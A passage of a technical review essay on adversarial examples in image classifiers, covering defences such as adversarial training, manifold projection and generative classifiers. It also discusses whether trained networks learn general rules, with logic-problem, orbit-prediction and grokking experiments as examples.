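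Other evidence supports the claim that photographs are close to every class. Szegedy's group chose a target label in advance and found, for every image they tried, a hard-to-see perturbation that made the network assign that label.

### Random planes through photographs

A method that doesn't start from static also gives very high estimates for the dimension of a class's set. Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022), in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, start from a photograph of a different class, choose d random directions, and search for the target class only along combinations of those directions. In three-dimensional space, a random line will usually miss another line but hit a plane. More generally, two flat surfaces usually meet if their dimensions add up to at least the dimension of the space. So if the search needs d directions to reach a probability of 50%, the estimated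 dimension of the class's set is 3,072 − d.

For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the estimate was above 3,000 for all ten classes, so about 70 random directions were always enough. Fort and Ganguli worked on both studies, but the two show opposite trends. In the 2022 experiments, networks with higher-dimensional sets were more accurate and more robust to random noise and other corruptions. The dimension rose when the training set grew from 250 images to 50,000 and fell when the researchers trained on random labels, which carry no useful information about new images.

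The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the 2022 study measured robustness to corruption, not to attacks, and used a different definition of dimension. Still, if more training data increases the dimension, it is hard to argue that a high dimension is a defect in itself.

The one exception to the trend was averaging the probabilities of several networks, which improved accuracy but lowered the dimension, presumably because most of the networks must then give an image a high probability. Averaging could be used to test the causal claim, since it changes the dimension without adversarial training. An older result gives little reason to expect it to help much against fooling images. When Nguyen's group averaged three networks, their search still found fooling images with at least 90% confidence for 231 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

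The studies' results for real photographs also differ. For single CIFAR-10 classes, Fort and colleagues report a participation ratio of about 260, while Salvatore's group report about 10. The higher figure looks like an error, because Fort's group also found that 98 directions hold 90% of the variance, and the ratio then can't exceed 98/0.9², or about 121.

### Dimension and volume

Neither method measures what share of the possible images a network assigns to a class. For example, a network might label as "cat" every image beyond a flat boundary, 3 units from the centre of the cube of valid images, in a direction that uses all 3,072 pixel values equally. Random static varies along this direction with a standard deviation of 0.29, so the boundary is more than ten standard deviations out, and only about one random image in 10²⁵ is beyond it. But a search from static moves each image about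 3 units in this direction and leaves the other 3,071 directions unchanged, so the participation ratio is about 3,071. The method with random planes gives a similar answer, because almost every line through a photograph eventually crosses a flat boundary.

Adversarial examples can also be close to a photograph while filling little of the space around it. Adding random noise to the photograph rarely produces one, so they must take up only a very small volume, according to *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs* (2026).

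Salvatore's group say they chose the ellipsoid's semi-axes to match an estimate of the volume of the standard network's set. But the ellipsoid has about 10²⁷⁵ times the volume of the cube that contains every valid image, so the estimate can't be right. In thousands of dimensions, two shapes with similar variances can have enormously different volumes.

It is much safer to claim only that networks accept exponentially many images that people would reject. Each value in a CIFAR-10 image has 256 levels, so there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images. A set containing only a fraction 10⁻²⁵ of them would still have about 10⁷³⁷³ images, almost all of which would look like static.

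The human category is also enormous. Shifting each value in one photograph of a cat by any whole number of levels from −8 to 8 gives about 10³⁷⁸⁰ images, and to a person practically all of them show the same cat. Because the values can shift independently, these images extend in all 3,072 directions. Comparing 10 to 20 dimensions with 3,060 therefore exaggerates the gap between people and networks, because the first figure describes photographs that people have collected and the second describes images that a search constructed.

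The participation ratio of the human category depends on which of its members we sample. Suppose full-size pictures show a cat in a square of 112 by 112 pixels, with static everywhere else. If the cats vary about as much as ordinary photographs do, the ratio is about 500 instead of 20. Shrinking the cat to 56 by 56 pixels, which is still larger than a CIFAR-10 photograph, raises the ratio to about 8,300. People would recognise the cat in all these pictures, but no ordinary collection of photographs contains them.

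## Whether defences close the gap

Each explanation of adversarial examples attributes them to something engineers can try to remove, such as weights that training did not change, fragile patterns in the data, or inputs that lie off the data manifold. If removing the suspected cause makes a classifier robust, that is evidence for the explanation. But the same change often removes several suspected causes at once.

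### Training against an attacker

Mądry and colleagues put the attacker into the training objective. In place of the ordinary risk, they minimise

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼D [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

S is the set of permitted perturbations, for example all those that change no pixel value by more than 8/255. The inner maximum is the highest loss they can cause on the image x while the label stays y. The expectation averages this worst case over the training distribution, and the outer minimum is over the network's parameters. Because nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, each training step approximates it by running projected gradient descent on a batch of images, then updates the parameters using the perturbed images as ordinary training examples. The objective does not include perturbations outside S.

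A linear classifier shows what this changes. Let the label y be +1 or −1, let the score be w·x, and let the attacker's L2 limit be ε. The worst perturbation lowers y(w·x) by ε‖w‖, so the loss becomes

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖ − y(w·x))).

In the earlier classifier with 900 inputs that were always zero, ordinary training never changed the 900 weights on them. Under the new loss, those weights make w longer without helping to classify anything, so gradient descent shrinks them. The new loss also penalises relying on any pattern so faint that an attacker can reverse it. With an L-infinity limit, ‖w‖ becomes the sum of the absolute weights, which is the source of the vulnerability according to the linearity argument. All these explanations predict that adversarial training will help, so its success isn't evidence for one over another.

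Mądry's group reached a robust accuracy of more than 89% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10. Their networks had to be much larger than those needed for ordinary classification, and they concluded that a robust decision boundary can be much more complicated than one that only separates the data. Paiton later found that adversarial training flattens the boundary near images. The two findings are in some tension, but a boundary can be flatter near images and still be harder to represent as a whole.

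### Robust accuracy since 2017

RobustBench is a public ranking of defended networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. If anyone finds a stronger attack on a network, RobustBench records the lower accuracy. The table gives the best CIFAR-10 results at a limit of 8/255 by year of publication, as of April 2026.

| Published | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on unperturbed images |
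|---|---|---|
| 2017 (Mądry and colleagues) | 44.0% | 87.1% |
| 2019 | 59.5% | 89.7% |
| 2020 | 65.9% | 91.1% |
| 2021 | 66.6% | 92.2% |
| 2023 | 71.1% | 93.3% |
| 2024 | 73.7% | 93.7% |

A network with ordinary training is 94.8% accurate without an attack and 0.0% accurate under attack. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 defended CIFAR-10 networks in the ranking at this limit, none of them from after 2024. The lack of recent progress may therefore be due as much to a lack of new entries as to a barrier. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best robust accuracy listed by RobustBench is 42.7%. On ImageNet, where the limit is only 4/255, the record in mid-2024 was about 59.6%.

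A defence's measured accuracy depends on the attack used to test it. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports that one defended network's accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet photographs was 48.4% under projected gradient descent and 42.4% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack can also miss errors. One defence on CIFAR-10 kept 71.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, but a further attack transferred from a related network reduced this to 64.2%. Another defence fell from 18.5% to 7.4% when attackers restarted their search more often. Three published defences keep less than 0.3% accuracy.

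### More data and larger networks

Christiano's guess in his exchange with Yudkowsky was that larger networks and more data would probably make adversarial training work. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how far this goes on CIFAR-10. They adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million artificial images, made by generative models. To the resulting losses they fitted the formula

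L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D here is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the dataset grow. E is the loss that remains however large they become, and it was lower when the artificial images were more like real ones.

The formula was a good guide within the tested range. According to the formula, the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, had too many for its training budget. A network with 79 million parameters then beat it by about one percentage point with the same amount of computation. A larger run, with 300 million artificial images, reached 73.7%, which still led the ranking in April 2026.

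When extrapolated, the formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time. The record run used somewhat more than 10²¹ operations. The best network size and the best dataset size each grow roughly as the square root of the computation, so a billionfold increase in computation would go with a network and a dataset each about 30,000 times larger. An extrapolation this long is fragile, and a better training method or network design could change all the constants in the formula.

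Bartoldson's group then tested whether people do better. AutoAttack had fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team labelled these perturbed images and later the originals. GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, also labelled the perturbed images. The people were right on about 64% of the perturbed images on average, and each did at least 21% worse on them than on the originals. If both the people and GPT-4 would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, the people's accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted plateau, and GPT-4's would be 85.3%.

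Some of the perturbed images no longer matched their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues classed an image as valid if two of the four labellers, or one confident person, gave the original label, and 727 images failed this test. For 39% of those, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. A perturbation of 8/255 can evidently change a 32-by-32-pixel picture of a horse enough that people no longer call it a horse. By the definition used here, such a picture isn't an adversarial example, because a person sees a relevant change.

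Without the invalid images, the network scores 79.5% and people score 96.5%. The human score is high partly because images that people failed to recognise were counted as invalid. There were also few labellers, and the attack had targeted the network, not them. But these weaknesses don't affect the 1,902 images that the network got wrong although the original label was still recognisable. On this evidence, an ideal classifier would score well below 100% on the benchmark, but still well above the best network.

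The scaling results partly support Christiano. Robust accuracy kept rising with model size and data, and its predicted ceiling is close to human accuracy. But with present methods, reaching that ceiling is predicted to require unattainable amounts of both.

### Balls around the training points

If adversarial examples lie just off a thin surface, a robust classifier has to be right everywhere within a distance ε of that surface. Adversarial training supplies examples only within ε of the training images. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) showed that these cover little of the surface's neighbourhood when the codimension is high.

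Take a manifold M of dimension k in a space of d dimensions, and let n be the number of training points on it. If ε is small compared with the manifold's curvature, the balls of radius ε around those points cover at most the following share of the neighbourhood's volume:

π^(k/2) · Γ((d − k)/2 + 1) / Γ(d/2 + 1) · n · ε^k / vol(M).

(Γ extends the factorial to fractions, with Γ(m + 1) = m! for whole numbers m.) This happens because in many dimensions nearly all of a ball's volume is close to its edge. With 3,072 inputs and a manifold of 26 dimensions, half of the neighbourhood is more than 0.9997ε from the manifold. At that distance, a ball of radius ε around a training point reaches only about 0.02ε sideways, so the balls around points that seem densely packed on the manifold leave almost all the space above it uncovered.

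Suppose the manifold is flat and the training points form a grid just fine enough that every point of the manifold is within ε of one of them. The balls then cover the manifold completely. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's bound limits their share of the surrounding neighbourhood to:

| Dimension of the manifold | With 100 inputs | With 3,072 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.0004% |
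| 10 | 0.01% | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ % |
| 26 | 0.005% | 4 × 10⁻²³ % |

*Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) concludes that the attacker used in training never searches most of the neighbourhood. It proposes replacing the ball that constrains the attacker with each example's Voronoi cell, the set of points closer to that example than to any other.

The argument predicts failure only if the network behaves arbitrarily outside the balls, and real networks don't. Most test photographs are so far from any training photograph that the balls around the two don't overlap, so a network that was robust only inside the training balls would have a robust accuracy near zero on test images. Mądry's network got 44%. The effect of adversarial training evidently extends to much of the region outside the training balls. The theorem shows that training in balls does not by itself guarantee robustness,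 but it can't show how far the network's inductive bias makes up for this.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also compared training in balls with a much simpler method, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. Their test case has two flat parallel sheets, one per class, 2 units apart. If an input is at height ε above the first sheet and its nearest training example is a distance δ along the sheet, the two are √(ε² + δ²) apart. The nearest-neighbour method is safe as long as this is no more than 2 − ε, the distance to the other sheet, so δ can be as large as 2√(1 − ε). Training in balls of radius 1 guarantees the right label only if the input is within 1 unit of the example, so δ can be at most √(1 − ε²). With ε = 0.5, these limits are 1.41 and 0.87. The number of examples needed grows as (1/δ)^k, where k is the dimension of the sheets, so on sheets of 26 dimensions training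 in balls needs about 340,000 times as many examples as the nearest-neighbour method.

This shows that vulnerability off the manifold depends on the learner as well as the codimension. It is less useful as practical advice, because pixel-by-pixel comparison classifies photographs far less accurately than a network does.

### Returning inputs to the manifold

The manifold explanation suggests a defence. Let π(x) be the point of the data manifold closest to x. A classifier that computes f(π(x)) instead of f(x) ignores any movement perpendicular to the manifold, so an attacker has to move x along the manifold to change the output.

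How much projection should help depends on the classifier's errors on the manifold. In the Squiggles task, attacks along the manifold did so little damage that perfect projection should restore most of the accuracy lost to pixel attacks. Attacks confined to Shamir's stand-in for the CIFAR-10 manifold needed an average L2 length of about 1.9, only slightly more than the 1.74 that the usual L-infinity limit permits. Even perfect projection onto that surface would therefore probably leave some photographs open to attack. For the concentric spheres, projection would achieve almost nothing, because nearly every direction runs along the manifold.

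Several defences use this idea. MagNet, from 2017, uses autoencoders trained on ordinary images. It rejects inputs that the autoencoders reproduce badly and classifies the reconstructions of the rest. Defense-GAN, from 2018, searches the images a generative network can produce for the one closest to the input, and classifies that image. Diffusion purification, from 2022, adds enough random noise to the input to mask a small perturbation, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise.

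All three defences did well in their first tests but worse once attackers took the whole defence into account. Attackers got past MagNet with perturbations only slightly larger than before. For Defense-GAN, they found adversarial examples among the images its generator could produce, which even a perfect projection would leave unchanged. Attacks on the complete defence succeeded less often, however. Diffusion purification at first seemed to rival the best adversarial training, but attacks that followed the gradient through all its steps greatly reduced its robust accuracy.

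The early results overstated robustness partly because these defences obstruct the attack without removing the errors. A search over several hundred steps has no simple gradient, and random noise changes the gradient each time. An attack that handles either badly misses errors that are still there, so the defence looks more robust than it is.

Some of the failures are consistent with the manifold explanation. The adversarial examples inside Defense-GAN's range are on-manifold errors, at least relative to the generator, and the explanation does not imply that projection would remove them. Other failures come from the learned projection, which is itself a network, so an attacker can look for a small change to the input that makes it return a quite different image. The projection also has to be precise. In Shamir's experiment the autoencoder moved a typical photograph farther than the attack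 did, so a classifier behind it has to tolerate larger changes than the attack makes. A surface with more dimensions would preserve more detail but also let more of the perturbation through. Engineers make the same trade-off in diffusion purification when they choose how much noise to add.

The failures of these three systems count only weakly against the manifold explanation, because nobody has an exact projection for photographs and the inexact projection may be at fault. It would count strongly against the explanation if an exact projection failed to help on a task where most directions lead off the manifold. Squiggles is such a task, and the evidence there supports the explanation.

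### Classifying with a model of the data

Unlike an ordinary classifier, a generative classifier learns, for each class separately, p(x | y), the probability of the image given the label. It then picks the class with the highest p(x | y)·p(y).

Suppose the images of each class lie on a surface M_y, with a little random noise of standard deviation σ in every direction off it. Near the surfaces, the model's log-probability is then roughly

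log p(x | y) ≈ −dist(x, M_y)² / (2σ²) + constant.

If the constants are about equal and the classes are about equally common, the classifier picks the closest surface. A perturbation perpendicular to both surfaces, and to the gap between them, adds the same amount to both squared distances, so it doesn't change which surface is closest. To change the answer, an attacker has to move the input half the distance to the other surface. So if adversarial examples arise because ordinary training doesn't control off-manifold directions, an accurate generative classifier should be much more robust.

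The best-known early attempt is ABS ("analysis by synthesis"), which Schott and others built for MNIST in 2018 with a separate generative model for each digit. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compare its accuracy under attack with that of Mądry's adversarially trained network:

| MNIST classifier | L-infinity attacks | L2 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained for L-infinity | 89% | 35% |
| ABS | 8% | 80% |
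| ABS with black-and-white inputs | 77% | 39% |

The first figure comes from Mądry's own tests, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others. Still, the generative classifier did extremely well against one kind of perturbation and failed against the other. Rounding each pixel to black or white deletes small changes, which explains part of the L-infinity result for the variant with black-and-white inputs.

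Schott's group thought Mądry's network had overfitted to the L-infinity norm. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell reply that it did exactly what it was trained to do, because the most robust boundary for one norm is not the most robust for another. They prove this for two concentric spheres. For the spheres in Gilmer's experiment, which have radii of 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions, the best L2 boundary stays 0.15 from the inner sphere everywhere, while the best L-infinity boundary comes within 0.033 of it in places. This difference between norms alone doesn't explain a score as low as 8%. People can read the digits under either attack, so the human boundary must be reasonably good for both norms.

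On CIFAR-10, generative models have improved robustness most by supplying training images. Nearly all the leading networks in the ranking were trained on millions of artificial images, and Bartoldson and colleagues reached 71.7% without any real ones. If the covering argument is right, robust training should need many examples, but the same is true of almost any account of learning in which robustness is harder to achieve than ordinary accuracy.

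### Gradients that people can interpret

If a classifier has stopped reacting to off-manifold changes, the directions that do change its answer should lead to other plausible images. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju made this idea exact in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*. They add small random noise u to an image, split off its off-manifold part, and define relative off-manifold robustness by the ratio

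E[ (f(x + u_off) − f(x))² ] / E[ (f(x + u) − f(x))² ].

A low ratio means the off-manifold part contributes little to the change in the output. For very small noise, f(x + u) − f(x) is the gradient multiplied by u, and the ratio becomes the share of the gradient's squared length that lies off the manifold. A model is therefore robust off the manifold, in this sense, exactly when its gradient points along the manifold.

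On Bordt's generated digits, the squared slope per direction was about 11 times as large along the manifold as off it in the ordinary networks, and nearly 90 times as large in the adversarially trained ones.

Srinivas and colleagues argue that adversarial training has this effect, even though the attacker may move in any direction, because the training objective also contains the cross-entropy loss on real images. Take a score s = a·u + b·v, where u varies with the class and v is always zero on the data. A penalty on a² + b² shrinks both weights, but the cross-entropy loss counteracts this only for a, because the loss rises if the score no longer separates the classes. If the penalty is too strong, the score flattens along u as well. Srinivas and colleagues therefore distinguish weak and excessive robustness from a middle range in which the model resembles the best possible classifier.

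Their theory also says that the gradient of the best possible classifier lies on what they call the signal manifold, which covers only the parts of the image that help to tell the classes apart. When cats and dogs appear against the same kinds of background, the background carries no information about the label, so the best possible classifier doesn't use it. Changing the grass behind a dog moves the image along the data manifold but shouldn't change the answer, so on this view it is not enough for a classifier to be robust only to changes off the data manifold.

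Testing perturbations on people is a more direct check than examining gradients. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo found that perturbations made for robust networks also mislead people, and that people were more easily fooled when the attacked network had first been made robust. Bartoldson and colleagues compare this with older experiments, in which perturbations made for ordinary networks fooled people only when they had very little time to look. With robust networks, people may fail to identify the right class even with extra time.

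This is hard to explain if adversarial training only hides a network's weaknesses from gradient-based attacks, since people don't use the network's gradient. The training must have moved the decision boundary closer to the human one, at least near these photographs. But the perturbations were larger than those used in the rankings. Gaziv's group allowed an L2 length of up to 30, while changing all 150,528 values in an ImageNet picture by 4/255 gives a length of about 6. We can therefore infer little from the result about the roughly 40% of photographs on which the best ImageNet networks still fail at the smaller limit, where people would mostly see no change.

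Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, objected in a comment on Davis's essay that adversarial training leaves the underlying problem unsolved. He suspects that it only makes a system give less weight to particular features. If so, a defended network should do badly against kinds of change that its training did not include, and there is evidence of this. Mądry's MNIST network, trained against small changes to every pixel, dropped to 0% accuracy when an attacker could change a few pixels by any amount. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites a benchmark that tested 16 networks against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. Accuracy against the worst of these attacks was below random guessing, though this is a harsh standard because the strongest settings may defeat any classifier. However, the errors that defended networks share with people suggest that adversarial training does more than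 Dai allows. It seems to correct the boundary around labelled images for the kinds of change used in training, and to do much less elsewhere.

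## Whether trained networks learn the rule or a substitute for it

Nobody can write down the rule that separates pictures of cats from other pictures, so experiments on photographs only show where a network's answers differ from people's. In logic, mechanics and arithmetic, we know the intended rule, so a program can compute the right answer to every problem. With small networks, researchers can sometimes also work out how the network gets its answers.

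### What would count as having learned the rule

One test, which uses only a network's outputs, is to train the network on one distribution of problems and test it on another that covers the same problems. The rule doesn't depend on how often each problem turns up, so a network that has learned it should do well on both. A network that fails hasn't learned the rule, but one that passes may still fail on problems that the test left out.

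The other test is to examine the network for an internal computation that gives the right answer for every input, even if a person would do it differently. This test also gives information about untested inputs, but it takes a lot of work and is so far practical mainly for small networks.

The two tests can disagree, because a table listing every possible answer passes any test of outputs but contains no rule. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, rules out such tables by requiring compression. On his account, understanding comes in degrees, and a system understands some property of its target if it has an internal model that captures real regularities, stays reliably connected to the target and supports good predictions. A regularity is real if a description of it takes less space than a list of the data and predicts much better than chance.

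### Logic problems sampled in two ways

In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) used simple logic problems. For example, Alice is smart and cautious. If she is smart, she is evil. If she is evil and cautious, she is sad. Is Alice sad? The rule for solving them, called forward chaining, is to keep adding whatever follows from the known facts until nothing new follows. The Alice example takes two steps. The problems use 5 to 30 adjectives, whose meanings don't matter, and up to 120 if-then rules with one to three conditions each. They need at most six steps.

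The network was BERT-base, an early 12-layer language model built as a transformer, the design behind most current language models. Zhang and colleagues began by setting its weights by hand so that the first layer reads the problem and each later layer carries out one step. This version solved every problem of up to ten steps, so BERT has enough capacity for the rule.

Then they tried to train it. If they had drawn problems uniformly, over 99.99% would have had 30 adjectives and 120 rules, so they used two other methods. In "rules first", they picked facts and rules at random and worked out the answer. In "answers first", they decided at random which adjectives were true, then picked facts and rules consistent with those choices. Both methods can produce every problem in the set. They generated 560,000 examples with each method, divided equally among the seven depths from zero to six steps.

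| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |
| Both | Both | 99.9% | 99.8% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
| Both | Answers first, with more alternative proofs | 98.1% | 92.5% | 65.8% | 55.2% |

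Unlike in Marcus's copying task, every problem here has some chance of appearing in training, but the network still fails when the proportions of problems change. Training on both samples doesn't fix this, because a small change to one of the sampling methods makes the network fail again.

The network trained on rules-first problems may have learned part of the rule, since it handles short chains in both samples. The network trained on answers-first problems learned much less. It got only 66.9% right even on rules-first problems that needed a single step.

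### Why the statistical cues cannot simply be removed

Zhang and colleagues argue that the networks rely on statistical cues. The most obvious cue is the number of if-then rules in a problem. Adding a rule can make more statements provable but never fewer, so the answer is more often "yes" when there are many rules. In the rules-first sample, the answer is "yes" for 49.9% of problems with 38 rules and for 92.7% of problems with 80. The exact relationship depends on the sampling method, so a network that uses it will make mistakes when the method changes.

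To test this, they balanced the rules-first sample so that "yes" and "no" were about equally common for each number of rules up to 80. The original network's accuracy on six-step problems fell from 95.5% to 88.3% on the balanced sample, so it had been using the cue. A network trained on the balanced sample got 68.1% of the six-step answers-first problems right, compared with 57.3% for the original network. Most of the gap remains, which suggests that the network also uses other cues.

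Careless data collection isn't to blame for these cues, because they follow from the logic itself. More facts also make "yes" more likely, and more conditions per rule make it less likely. Balancing them all would be very expensive. Suppose a share p of the problems with some combination of cues have the answer "yes", and p is above one half. Balancing keeps all the "no" problems and an equal number of "yes" problems, so engineers have to generate

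1 / (2(1 − p))

times as many problems as they keep. Among problems with 15 facts, p is 0.908 and the factor is more than 5. If the average number of conditions is also fixed within a narrow range, p is 0.975 and the factor is 20. With exactly 58 rules as well, p is 0.991 and the factor is about 56. Other combinations can be worse, and nobody can list all the cues.

These experiments show that the network uses one particular cue, but not that it uses only cues. They also cover only one model, which had to answer in a single pass through its layers. The result may not hold for later language models, which can write out intermediate steps.

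### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A network can also be accurate on its own task without learning the more general rule behind it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict planets' next positions. The training data came from 10 million simulated solar systems, each with up to ten planets. The simulation included the star's pull on each planet but not the planets' pull on one another. On new systems, the predictions had an R² above 0.9999, so the typical error was less than 1% of the standard deviation of the positions.

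To find out whether the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, they looked at how it adapted to a related task. Newton's law gives the force between two bodies as

F = G · m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance and G is a constant. If the network already represents these quantities, it should need only a few examples to learn to predict forces. Vafa and colleagues continued its training on the orbits of our own solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. Its predictions for the other points were poor.

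They then trained it to predict the size of the force in 10,000 systems, and used a program to search for a formula that fitted the predictions. Five different sets of systems produced five different formulas, one of which was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)). Three of the five didn't contain the distance. The same search recovered Newton's law every time from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities. The odd formulas are probably a sign that no simple law fits the network's predictions, rather than something the network computes.

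However, the comparison isn't entirely fair, because a planet's own mass cancels out of its acceleration, which is GM/r², where M is the star's mass. The planet's path therefore contains almost no information about its mass, and an astronomer who saw only the path could not work out the force either. Two further results partly answer this objection. For our solar system, Vafa and colleagues rescaled the forces so that the largest on each orbit was 1, which removes the masses, and the network still did badly. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses orbiting their common centre of mass, where the masses can be inferred from the positions, and the formula they found was F ∝ m₁/eʳ.

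Newton's law may also be the wrong rule to look for. Kepler's laws, which describe the shape and timing of the orbits, predict these simulated paths exactly and don't involve force, so a network could learn the right rule for its training task without learning Newton's. The study is therefore good evidence that the network didn't learn general mechanics, but weaker evidence about how it predicts orbits.

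Vafa's group trained networks of five designs to predict the next move in the board game Othello from the moves so far. Their top prediction was a legal move about 90% of the time or more. When the researchers then trained one of the networks to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong, but the legal moves on the wrong board frequently matched those on the real one. The network had kept enough information about the board to predict legal moves, which was all that its original training rewarded.

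They also gave each board a random label, trained the networks on 100 labelled move lists, and checked whether different lists leading to the same board got the same predictions. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the transformer scored 0.70 after its training on games, while an identical transformer with random starting weights scored 0.71. The other four designs scored higher after training on games, but all five became worse at telling different boards apart.

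Building part of the rule into the architecture can help, as Marcus and Xu's group also found. Vafa and colleagues cite an earlier network that was designed around Newton's laws of motion and recovered the law of gravitation from orbital data.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that give practically the same output on every input. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so its complete behaviour is a single picture, here a roughly symmetrical skull. One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors repeatedly chose pictures they liked and an evolutionary algorithm produced variations on them. Kumar's group gave the other network the same architecture, started it from random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull.

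Because the input is only a position, the output of every hidden unit can also be drawn as a picture. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and later layers build on it. Changing a single weight can open the skull's mouth or make it wink. In the network trained by gradient descent, the hidden units show irregular patches, and the symmetry appears only at the output. Changing any weight in this network distorts the picture in a meaningless way.

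Kumar and colleagues call the second network's representation fractured, because it computes the same thing separately in several places, and entangled, because parts that should be independent affect one another. Because directions other than those of individual units might reveal more order, they also examined principal components and random changes to all the weights together. The difference between the networks remained.

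Both networks pass the output test, so the second one succeeded at its task. Little in its training by gradient descent favoured learning the symmetry, since the training data contained every pixel and the loss measured only colour. But visitors to Picbreeder favoured networks whose variations looked interesting. The fixed target may matter more than gradient descent. In an earlier experiment that Kumar's group cite, the evolutionary algorithm also produced larger, more complicated networks when it was given a Picbreeder image as a fixed target.

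### Adding numbers by turning a circle

The best evidence that gradient descent can find a rule comes from modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. With a modulus of 113, any sum of 113 or more wraps around, so 55 + 71 = 126 becomes 13. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 112. Its accuracy on the remaining pairs eventually came close to 100%.

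A person would add the numbers and subtract 113 if necessary. The network turns them into angles instead. It uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency k, the number t corresponds to kt/113 of a full turn. For 55 + 71 at frequency 14, the calculation goes like this:

1. The number 55 corresponds to 770/113 turns. Without the six full turns, this is an angle A of 293.1°. The number 71 gives an angle B of 286.7°. The network stores their cosines, 0.392 and 0.288, and their sines, −0.920 and −0.958.
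2. It combines these using cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B, which gives −0.768, and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B, which gives −0.640. They are the cosine and sine of 219.8°, the angle for 13. The wrap-around needs no extra step, because a full turn doesn't change an angle.
3. For each possible answer c, with angle C, it computes cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C. This is exactly 1 when c is 13 and smaller for any other c.
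4. It adds up the results from all five frequencies and picks the answer with the highest total.

A single frequency barely separates some of the answers, which is why the last step helps. If all five frequencies count equally, the scores are:

| Possible answer | Score at frequency 14 | Total over five frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| 5 | 0.998 | 1.40 |
| 29 | 0.994 | 2.59 |
| 14 | 0.712 | −1.97 |

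No wrong answer has a total above 2.6.

Nanda's group found these sines and cosines in the weights and in the outputs of the hidden units. They then checked that the network depends on them. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs greatly increased the loss, while removing everything else reduced it by 70%. When they instead removed the ten directions through which the hidden units pass on these sines and cosines, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

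### From memorising to generalising

The network didn't start with this method. It soon got every training pair right, but its accuracy on other pairs stayed low until around 10,000 passes through the training data and then rose sharply. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

To see what happened during the delay, Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the network's outputs and measured the loss on the training pairs. If the network had memorised the pairs, this should make little difference. Up to pass 1,400, the loss without the five frequencies fell along with the ordinary training loss, so the network was memorising. From pass 1,400 to pass 9,400 it rose, although the ordinary loss hardly changed on either training or test pairs. The network was gradually switching to trigonometry on pairs it could already answer from memory. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000,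 the memorised part faded and the test loss suddenly fell. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) argues that this drop came late because what the network had memorised acted as noise and hid the general method until then.

Weight decay seems to cause the change. Once the training loss is close to zero, the penalty on large weights is the main thing still changing the network. Memorising takes extra weight for each additional pair, while the trigonometric method needs the same amount for any number of pairs, so with enough pairs it fits them with smaller weights. In Nanda's experiments, weaker weight decay delayed grokking, and without weight decay or another form of regularisation it didn't happen. With much more training data, the network generalised without a delay.

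The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one. This account correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when training continues on too few examples. A successful prediction is stronger evidence than an explanation worked out afterwards.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the change a move from rote memorisation to principled understanding. That fits Freeborn's definition, since a few frequencies replace a long list of sums. But the understanding is narrow. The network cannot receive a number above 112, and its weights fix the modulus, so there are no unfamiliar inputs on which the method could fail.

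### Similar networks with different methods

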